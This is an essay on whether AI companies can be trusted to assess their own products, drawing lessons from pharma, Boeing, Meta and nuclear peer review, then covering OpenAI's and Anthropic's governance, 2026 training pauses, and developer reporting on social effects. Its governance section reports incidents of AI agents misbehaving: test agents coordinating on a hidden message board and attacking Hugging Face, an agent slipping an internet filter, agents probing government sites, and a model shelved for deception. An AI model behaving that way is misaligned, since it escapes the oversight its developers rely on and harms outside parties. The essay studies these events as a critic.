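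A review found that studies funded by the manufacturer were 27% more likely than independent studies to find that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a conclusion in the product's favour. If 50 out of every 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 company-funded ones would. The review did not establish a difference in reported harms between the two groups. Its estimate was so imprecise that company-funded studies might have been a third less likely to report favourable results on harms, or almost three times as likely.

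Lundh and colleagues applied the standard checks for bias in medical research and concluded that the flaws covered by those checks could not explain the gap. Company-funded studies even did better than other studies on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often.

According to TranspariMED (2017), which campaigns for open reporting of trials, the reviewers suggested that sponsors can influence outcomes by how they frame the question and by selectively reporting favourable results. Sponsors can also compare their drug with a weak alternative. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. Even a flawless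 trial of this kind may not show whether a competitor's drug is better.

Some of the favourable results could also have an innocent explanation. Late-stage trials are expensive, so companies presumably run them mostly on drugs that already look promising, and good results should then be common. But this would not explain conclusions that overstate the results.

The size of the bias varies by field. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher when the drink's maker had paid for the study. None of the 16 experiments funded only by industry had an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the other 19. In surgery the evidence is mixed. Of the 11 studies counted in *Association of industry sponsorship and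 positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, five found a link between funding and outcome and six did not.

Exxon knew the truth and misled the public about it. A drug company that designs a trial to favor its own drug may also mislead itself, because nobody has run the trial that would have shown the problem. AI developers seem likely to make the same mistake. The makers of the office model could test it against junior analysts working alone, against a rival's model, or against a junior and a senior working together, and each comparison would suggest a different answer about whether firms still need juniors. A reviewer who only checked whether the staff had run the chosen test properly would miss the bias in choosing it.

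### Boeing and the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, new flight software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor gave it false readings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft as safe, but it leaves part of that work to manufacturers under a programme that Congress requires, according to Good Morning America. Some Boeing employees were therefore judging Boeing's aircraft on the government's behalf.

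The Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee blamed both Boeing and the FAA. The committee's summary, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), lists faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA.

Federal guidelines assume that a pilot will respond within four seconds if the software activates by mistake, but one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator. According to Business Jet Traveler, Boeing did not share this result with the FAA or its customers, and no rule required it to. It also did not disclose that a light meant to warn pilots when sensors disagreed, which was supposed to be standard equipment, did not work on about 80% of the fleet.

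The Boeing employees who worked for the FAA were best placed to tell it about safety problems. House investigators found cases in which they had not done so, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). The investigators also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", and that competition with Airbus had led Boeing to cut costs and protect the schedule. Whistleblowers later told the Senate Commerce Committee that the FAA's certification offices were understaffed and that the risk of undue pressure remained.

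This case is a reason to doubt that market pressure will keep AI companies careful. Crashes are sudden and widely reported, investigators can trace them to the manufacturer, and victims' families can sue. Boeing was also rich enough to pay damages. It had nearly every selfish reason a company can have to be careful, and these were not enough. So even for harms a developer would have to pay for, such as the office model breaking into a client's network, its incentives can't replace outside checks on its work.

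The case also shows that an outside regulator can still depend on the company it oversees. The FAA had the legal power to keep the aircraft from flying, whereas no American agency can block an AI model on such broad safety grounds. But the FAA relied on Boeing's staff for information, and its managers gave way to Boeing even when the agency's own experts objected.

### Meta's research on teenagers

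Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, employed researchers to study how its apps affect young people. The public learned of their findings because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied internal documents and gave them to The Wall Street Journal, which began publishing reports on them in September 2021. According to one internal slide, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. The company replied that the newspaper had picked the worst result. It said that for 11 of the 12 problems listed on a slide, more of the girls with the problem thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt.

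Both statements can be true. A survey of what teenagers think is making them unhappy can't establish the cause, so Meta did not know how much harm Instagram did the way Exxon knew how much the planet would warm. But Meta had a specific warning about an identifiable group that parents could not see.

The legal consequences took five years. The newspaper reports led state attorneys general to investigate, according to Ortutay's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), and 29 states sued in 2023. On March 24, 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in a case about social media addiction, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). It awarded the plaintiff $6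 million, including $2.1 million in punitive damages against Meta (Law360, 2026). The evidence in both trials included staff studies, according to TechDefused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms*. Meta says that teen mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", and it has appealed the Los Angeles verdict, AP (2026) reported in July.

In August, about a week into a trial of the states' claims, Meta agreed to settle them for up to $17 billion over ten years, so the trial produced no verdict on whether it had hidden the risks. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). The payment averages at most $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

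The terms help more to explain why a company might know of a problem and not act. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists them. Meta will block notifications to teenagers at night and during school hours, hide the number of likes, and limit under-18s to two hours a day unless a parent lifts the limit. Turning off notifications at night required no new technology. If other platforms agree to similar terms, the daily limit will fall to one hour. Meta was apparently willing to accept a stricter rule only if its competitors did too, like the developers in the racing models, who slow down more under a common rule than on their own. The settlement, which still needs a court's approval, also gives an independent auditor broad access to information and the right to take concerns to the attorneys general.

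Meta's case is the closest of these to the office model's. The product is software, millions of people use it, the harm has many possible causes, and the company has the best data. The lawyers who advise against investigating could also cite this case, because if Meta had never surveyed teenagers, there would have been no slide to leak.

### Peer inspection of American nuclear plants

Self-assessment can work. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that run American nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another, though no law required it. INPO teams that include experienced operators from other companies visit each plant and judge it against standards the industry helped write. *Hostages of Each Other*, an independent study by Joseph Rees from 1994, describes the result as a surprising success and credits it with much of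 the improvement in safety since the accident.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) puts pressure on chief executives. They meet behind closed doors every year and see the plants ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb. In *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (Claims Journal, 2010), the chairman of one power company said he always knew what was going on at his two nuclear reactors but knew less about two of his coal-fired units. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, also points to its exclusive focus on nuclear safety, blunt language, numerical grades, confidentiality and effect on insurance rates.

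The companies accepted all this because an accident at one plant would hurt every other plant, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. The commentator Jack Devanney adds that under the Price-Anderson Act the plants in effect insured one another, so each would help pay for the others' accidents, and that a plant that refused INPO's inspections would find it almost impossible to get insurance. In the earlier inequality, these arrangements raised s, the share of the harm that each company bears, and they also made each company bear part of the harm from the others' accidents.

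Most of these witnesses are insiders, and INPO's reports are confidential, so outsiders can't easily check the claims. INPO has also always worked alongside a regulator. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's own trade body, credits both INPO and a strong independent regulator for two decades of improvement. Claims Journal reported that a White House commission considered a similar body for offshore oil after the Deepwater Horizon spill, and that its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said the body would have to add to strong federal regulation, not replace it.

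AI developers share a reputation too, but they lack most of the other conditions. Power companies mostly served different regions, so an engineer from one could inspect another without learning how to take its customers. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would see a direct competitor's next product. No insurance scheme makes AI companies pay for one another's accidents, and they have no regulator comparable to the NRC. Peer inspection might still work for problems on which they gain little by keeping secrets, such as stopping a model from escaping its test environment. It's hard to see how it would help with the loss of junior jobs, because INPO checks whether a plant is safe to run, and AI companies don't have to pay when a competitor puts trainees out of work.

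### Do these cases apply to AI?

The most obvious difference is that AI developers, unlike tobacco executives, publicly warn that their own products might kill everyone. These warnings make it less likely that developers are hiding the general idea that AI is dangerous, but Exxon and Meta withheld more specific findings. A company risks little by saying "AI may displace many workers", since people have heard it before and it implicates no customer. Publishing "Law firms that bought our model cut their trainee intake by a third" would be much more useful, but also much riskier for the company. So the general warnings are weak evidence about whether a developer would disclose a finding like that.

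The effects of AI are also newer and harder to measure. Exxon was forecasting a single number, using physics that outside scientists already understood, and could wait decades to see whether it was right. A forecast of trainee hiring has no settled theory behind it, and the AI model may be obsolete before the data arrive. AI companies therefore probably know less about their social effects than Exxon knew about the climate. This makes a deliberate cover-up less likely, but it makes wishful interpretation easier and slow correction more dangerous. In the tobacco industry, 44 years passed between the founding of the tobacco committee and the settlement that closed it.

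Famous scandals are also a biased sample. We know what tobacco and oil executives wrote because somebody sued them or leaked their files, and people rarely leak memos about problems a company found and fixed. If 95 out of 100 companies had assessed their products honestly, the best-known archives would still come mostly from the other five. We can therefore learn from these cases how self-assessment fails, but not how often. Evidence that doesn't start from a scandal is scarcer, but it includes the drug review and an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

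The drug review is therefore the best guide to what to expect from an AI company with no history of scandal. The company will probably do competent research with real data, but it will have a moderate tendency to ask questions that suit it and to claim somewhat more than the results support. Outsiders can look for both problems without proving that anyone lied. They can ask who chose the comparison and what the obvious alternative was, and read the results before the conclusions.

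## Do charters, boards and trusts hold commercial pressure in check?

Exxon, Boeing and Meta were ordinary corporations, so the directors who might have overruled management answered to stockholders. OpenAI and Anthropic have given some of that power to other bodies. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, and a trust with no financial stake in Anthropic elects most of Anthropic's directors. If these bodies work as intended, either company could hold back the office model to avoid harming strangers, even if its investors lost money.

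### Who can overrule whom

Both companies are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must weigh profit, the public purpose in the company's charter, and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). A graduate who can't find a first job because of the office model is arguably materially affected, so directors may consider her interests without betraying their investors.

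She can't force them to, though. Delaware's statute lets only stockholders sue over the balance, and they must together own 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's offering price, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, which a wealthy individual could afford. OpenAI is unlisted and valued at $1.25 trillion, so plaintiffs there would need $25 billion worth. Even qualified plaintiffs could rarely compel the restraint that the law permits, because the statute protects directors who made an informed and disinterested decision unless no sensible person would have approved it.

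The companies differ more in who chooses the directors:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Alphabet (Google DeepMind), Meta, SpaceX (xAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints directors | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority, and the founders' votes decide the rest | Stockholders |
| Who can remove them | The Foundation | The trust can remove those it elected, and the founders' votes decide on the rest | Stockholders |
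| What directors must serve | On safety and security, only the mission; otherwise a balance of interests | A balance of interests | The corporation and its stockholders |
| Who can go to court | California's attorney general, under a signed agreement, and very large stockholders | Stockholders with about $2 million of shares | Stockholders |

In the last column, "stockholders" mostly means founders. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet, Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX. A founder with that much control can ignore investors who want faster sales, but nobody can stop him if he wants them himself. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, and Google ended the talks in 2021. xAI began in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada and had dropped that status by May 2024. Whoever controls the votes can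 therefore abandon a company's public purpose unless somebody else can veto the change.

### OpenAI's foundation

At OpenAI, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, insisted on such a veto. The company had first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025). It changed the plan after pressure from Jennings and Bonta. In the final restructuring, completed in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft's share was 27%, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025).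 The Foundation's control doesn't depend on the size of its stake, because it owns a special class of stock with the sole right to appoint directors.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains Bonta's conditions. When directors of the business decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not stockholders' financial interests. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee has an effective right of approval over these decisions and can halt a release even if the model falls within the company's own risk thresholds. The Foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of mission. A San Francisco court would settle disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

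These rules are stricter on dangerous behaviour than any that Anthropic's directors face. But they apply only to "safety and security", and Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not published how it interprets those words. The committee would clearly have authority if the office model broke into a client's network, but probably not if the model only ended the hiring of trainees. In that case, the directors would go back to balancing the graduate's interests against the investors'.

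The Foundation's board oversees the business, but nine of its ten directors also sit on the business's board. The exception is Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. Not For Private Gain counts six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and two directors who joined in July 2026 run large corporate customers of OpenAI. The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. With about a month left, OpenAI had not named one.

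Robert Weissman, who co-leads the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. In May 2026, however, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that his committee had twice formally requested a delay of models, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. This is the clearest known case of a governing body at an AI company slowing a product down. The public doesn't know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what they cost the company, so it's unclear whether the committee prevailed against strong commercial pressure or requested delays that the company had little reason to resist.

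A different weakness became clear that July, when about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during tests that should have kept them isolated. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the timeline from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports. The agents had been communicating on an improvised message board since May 12. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing on July 7. After the attack, the company took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

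The agreement with Bonta gives the committee authority over this kind of decision. As of September, OpenAI had not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings, though it said the committee would oversee the investigation. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the business. They can stop a release because staff have to bring releases to them, but they can't stop a test they don't know about. The aviation regulator had a similar problem with Boeing because it relied on the company's employees to report what was wrong.

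### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board through a single share that pays nothing and never expires (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Four of the trust's five seats were filled when Anthropic filed for its share sale. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

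Anthropic said Bernanke's appointment would help it better anticipate how AI affects workforces. That is much closer to the problem of the junior office staff than anything OpenAI's safety committee is known to handle. But a trustee has little direct power. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that, under the prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees who wanted to delay the office model would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

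Until recently, the directors chosen by Anthropic's trust may not have been able to outvote the rest of the board. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) counted seven board seats in early October. The trust had filled three of its four seats, and the fourth had been empty since a director resigned in May. The other three belonged to Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, the president; and a director elected by investors. The chief executive breaks ties, so Dario Amodei could in principle have won a vote that all the trust's directors opposed. The trust could have prevented this by filling its empty seat.

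Stockholders may also be able to overrule the trust. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. According to loops, the trust agreement was still unpublished in early October, so outsiders couldn't check how large a majority that would take.

Since the share sale, the founders' special share has protected the company from impatient investors. According to the prospectus, ordinary stockholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes. The founders keep this power until fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds the share. If Anthropic held back the office model for a year, investors could sell their stock but couldn't vote anyone out.

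The founders, however, have a financial interest in the company's success. By Lichtenberg's figures, each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. Their pledge to give away 80% of their equity reduces what each stands to gain personally, but they may still want the company to be worth more so that they can give more. The trustees have no such stake, but the founders hold most of the day-to-day power. There is no public account, comparable to Kolter's testimony, of the trust changing management's mind.

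### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's first governance structure gave its board even more formal power, which the board used once. On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" (Washington Post, reposted by techyes). The directors owed no duty to investors and didn't need anyone's permission. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no board seat and learned of the decision only minutes before it became public.

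Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. At least 700 employees, over 90% of OpenAI's staff, threatened to leave. Many of them expected to sell shares soon in a deal valuing the company at about $86 billion. The directors had the legal right to wait, but they would have been left running a company with hardly any staff. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

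There is only weak evidence that financial interests overrode safety concerns in this episode, although people often describe it that way. A law firm hired by the new board concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The old board also never gave staff a detailed explanation, so employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and directors who wouldn't state their case. The episode does show that the right to dismiss a chief executive gives a board little power if the staff and the main investor can take the business elsewhere.

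Anthropic's trust would face the same difficulty. A board majority chosen by the trust could presumably dismiss Amodei, but his six co-founders hold senior posts and many of the researchers joined to work with them. Employees are probably less likely to resign over the delay of a single model, so Kolter's committee may have more power in practice than the 2023 board had, even though its formal powers are narrower.

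Employees can also push for caution, but those most worried about safety have often resigned. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling very powerful AI, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had just launched GPT-4o. A company representative admitted to the Post that it had compressed the safety review, though a spokesperson said the launch "didn't cut corners". Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, writing that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions there. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced he was leaving days before the Hugging Face attack.

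People leave jobs for many reasons, and some of these researchers, including Leike, moved to a competitor. Economists and policy researchers have also resigned over what they could publish. Each resignation may embarrass the company briefly, but it removes someone who would have objected to the next decision. The 2023 threat to resign worked because nearly all the staff made it at once, and there have never been enough safety researchers to do the same.

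### Who can rewrite the safety framework

A safety framework is a promise a company makes before it comes under commercial pressure. Its value depends on who can change it later, and in practice management has most of that power. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result.

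OpenAI tightened the framework in April 2025 by requiring separate reports on whether safeguards work. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes these reports as a way to add detail about how the company designs and verifies its safeguards. The same revision also loosened the rules, letting OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. The update came shortly after reports that the company had cut the time for safety reviews, according to The Decoder, and an OpenAI manager replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance".

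The revision also removed persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through other policies, such as limits on political campaigning. Persuasion was one of the few societal consequences in the document, so its removal deserves more attention here than most of the coverage gave it. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework, although no charity or trust oversees the company.

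Anthropic made a larger retreat in February 2026. Since 2023 it had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training more capable models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place first. It dropped that unilateral promise in the new version, arguing that the world might end up less safe if one careful developer stopped while others carried on. In exchange, it committed to more disclosure, including regular risk reports. Under the old policy, changes needed approval from the board, which had to consult the trust first. The board and the trust therefore either agreed with the retreat or couldn't prevent it.

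The reasoning makes economic sense, since a promise to stop alone is expensive and, as in Gan's model, achieves little. But a promise that lapses when rivals are reckless gives people outside the company the least protection when they most need it. OpenAI's founding charter contains an unusually strong promise of this kind, to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to artificial general intelligence first. The charter is still on OpenAI's website, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to disclose whether it still stands by the promise and how it would carry it out.

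The law has begun to make some of these promises binding. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with that law and European rules. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Critics reply that nobody can enforce the practices that go beyond the law. Not For Private Gain, which compared the two documents, says the second leaves out the commitment to stop development at a critical danger level and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input on its tests. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies mostly to models that customers can already use, though the Hugging Face attack came from tests inside the company. The fine is also small for OpenAI, which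 takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes at its third-quarter rate of sales.

The older framework did constrain the company in August 2026. It committed OpenAI to pausing development if a model reached "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and OpenAI had found signs that an unreleased model called Astra might be at that level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company paused part of its training for two weeks, but it had never worked out the safeguards for a model that dangerous and had to improvise them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI conceded the framework, written largely in 2023, was obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, and promised a new version.

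### The pauses of 2026

That autumn, three more decisions delayed models. They are the best available test of whether these companies will give up something they want, as long as we consider who made each decision, what the company gave up and whether it had much choice.

OpenAI's second pause followed an accident on September 20, when an agent in training found a gap in the filter that should have kept it off the live internet and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case had assumed this couldn't happen unnoticed. OpenAI stopped that training run and later halted all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Work resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

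The wider halt was probably shorter than that. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the decision to September 25 or soon after, hours after OpenAI disclosed that other agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal websites. Lawmakers were already pressing the companies to slow down. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, recounts that in June the US government had taken Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's. With a known security hole, bad publicity and a recent example of what Washington might do, almost any management would have paused, whatever its charter required.

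The new monitoring that OpenAI announced in August is better evidence of its priorities than the pause, because it costs money for as long as it runs. The company expected it to use about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*. After a pause ends, staff can make up some of the lost time, but computing power used for monitoring can't go to customers or research.

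OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of restraint. The company had planned to release the model in October. Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved it, and that its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. These tests check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal, as summarised by Reuters, reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Given its finances, OpenAI would have welcomed a new flagship model.

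No outside body had ordered OpenAI to hold the model back, and the reason came from the company's own tests. Still, a deceptive model that ignores instructions is also a bad product. Customers would have noticed some of the faults, so OpenAI would have borne a fairly large share of the harm. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the delay lasted between two and seven weeks. Jain's explanation suggests that management made the decision. If Kolter's committee demanded the delay, OpenAI has missed a good opportunity to show that its governance works.

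Anthropic's delay is different because, according to Amodei, no incident prompted it. He announced on November 30 that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. Anthropic wanted time to secure the model's weights, the files a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment. It also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making future models more capable.

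Still, pressure had been building for months. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to help develop ways to slow automated AI research. It said every company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei had called for a slowdown in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, so doing nothing would have made him look insincere. But he deserves more credit for meeting an expectation he had created than he would for reacting to a break-in.

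Anthropic's existing models kept selling, so the delay cost the company whatever extra revenue the next model would have brought in during those six weeks, which outsiders can't calculate. Investors seemed unworried. The shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that the founders needed their special votes to protect them from angry stockholders.

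The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a forecasting model to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The postponement is much shorter than six weeks because smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues and competitors don't stop at all. The estimate depends on a forecast of how AI will speed up AI research, which nobody has yet been able to test. It also doesn't measure how much safer Anthropic's model will be if the company uses the six weeks well.

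The 14-day wait might achieve more, because Anthropic would repeat it for every new model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that the 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. The 60-day wait in their title is the shortest that Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone. During either wait, researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared Amodei's first proposal to braking from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he revises the lower speed to 85.

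Amodei defends six weeks as a "very substantial" delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He rejects stopping completely because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Lifland calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Amodei considers the delay large relative to his lead over competitors, while his critics consider it tiny relative to the time they think safety research needs. Amodei's comparison is more useful for judging whether Anthropic will give up some of its lead for the sake of caution, but his critics' comparison is more useful for judging whether people are safe.

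Some critics had doubted that Anthropic would slow down at all. When the company earlier floated a worldwide mechanism for slowing down, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". The November delay is evidence against that view, though it lasted only a few weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, raised an objection that is harder to answer. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs slowdowns that are predictable and that others can verify, "not just ad hoc decisions". Management chose the timing and length of these pauses and can change both next year.

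OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* says the company's structure has "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". This may be true on paper. Yet apart from the two delays Kolter described, the public accounts of restraint at either company credit executives and staff. The special structures may still have helped, because they made it harder for investors to punish those executives, and directors may have argued for caution in meetings that nobody has described.

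The companies slowed down over escaped agents, hacking, deception and the theft of model weights, which could also damage the companies themselves. None of the autumn's decisions concerned employment. OpenAI's Foundation has made jobs and economic impact one of its areas for grants, and in March it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion within a year across all its programmes, about half a percent of the value of its stake. Grants might help the graduate retrain after the office model arrives, but they give her no say in when the company releases it.

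## What do developers report about the social effects of their models?

An outsider who wanted to know how the office model would affect other people would probably start with its system card. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) was the first large study of how much developers report on social effects in such documents. It covers 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model, counting the system card, technical paper, blog posts and press releases for one launch as a single report, and 248 sources that appeared after release. Outsiders produced 211 of the later sources and developers 17. In the other 20, a developer tested its own model alongside other companies' models.

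The researchers looked for seven subjects:

- biased or stereotyped output
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance, for example between languages
- environmental costs
- privacy
- the financial cost of building and running the model
- the pay and conditions of people who label training data or moderate content

Each report received a score from 0 to 3 on each subject. Reporting nothing scored 0, a vague sentence such as "we check for bias" scored 1, and a result on a named test scored 2. A score of 3 required enough detail about the method for readers to understand the result and put it in context. For the two kinds of cost, a developer could score 1 just by naming the hardware, since others might estimate the cost from that. Two people independently scored a sample of 390 items and agreed exactly on 85% of them.

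The scale measures detail rather than quality, so a full account of a badly designed test scores 3 while a passing mention of an excellent one scores 1. Reuel and colleagues also considered only what a developer can examine before anyone builds the model into a product, which excludes effects on employment and inequality. Their seventh subject covers the workers who help make a model, not those it replaces. The developer of the office model could therefore get full marks on all seven subjects without mentioning trainees.

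### Mostly silence

Developers scored an average of 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. Part of this gap comes from how Reuel and colleagues built the sample. A developer got a zero for every subject it left out. But the researchers found the outside papers by searching for these subjects, so an outsider who ignored privacy had no privacy score rather than a zero. The outside papers had also passed peer review, where referees insist on the kind of detail that earns a higher score.

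The published counts allow a rough correction. Across 186 launch reports and seven subjects, developers reported nothing in 873 of 1,302 cases, or about two thirds. Where they did report something, they averaged about 1.7. Outsiders still gave more detail, but the bigger problem is that developers usually left the subject out.

The average at launch, including zeros, was only 0.56. The 0.77 figure apparently includes the fuller accounts that some developers published later. For example, OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without any report on its social effects, and results on its fairness appeared a year and a half later. By then, many customers had presumably chosen their model.

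Reuel and colleagues also used a statistical method called regression to account for the year, the type of organisation, whether anyone could download the model, and differences between companies and countries. On six subjects, developers still had much lower odds than outsiders of reaching any given score. Their odds were about one-ninth of outsiders' odds for financial costs and about one-hundredth for unequal performance. These estimates come from the same lopsided sample, so their direction is more reliable than their size.

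The regression could not produce a useful estimate for data labour because the sample contained no outside sources on it. Of the 186 launch reports, 15 (8.06%) mentioned the subject. Outsiders can test a model for bias by using it, but they can't learn from its answers what the people who labelled its training data were paid.

### Scores by company and by quarter

These are the average scores of seven developers' launch reports:

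| Developer (releases) | All seven | Bias | Sensitive content | Environment | Unequal performance | Privacy | Data labour | Financial cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (15) | 1.30 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 1.33 | 1.27 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Meta (8) | 1.18 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
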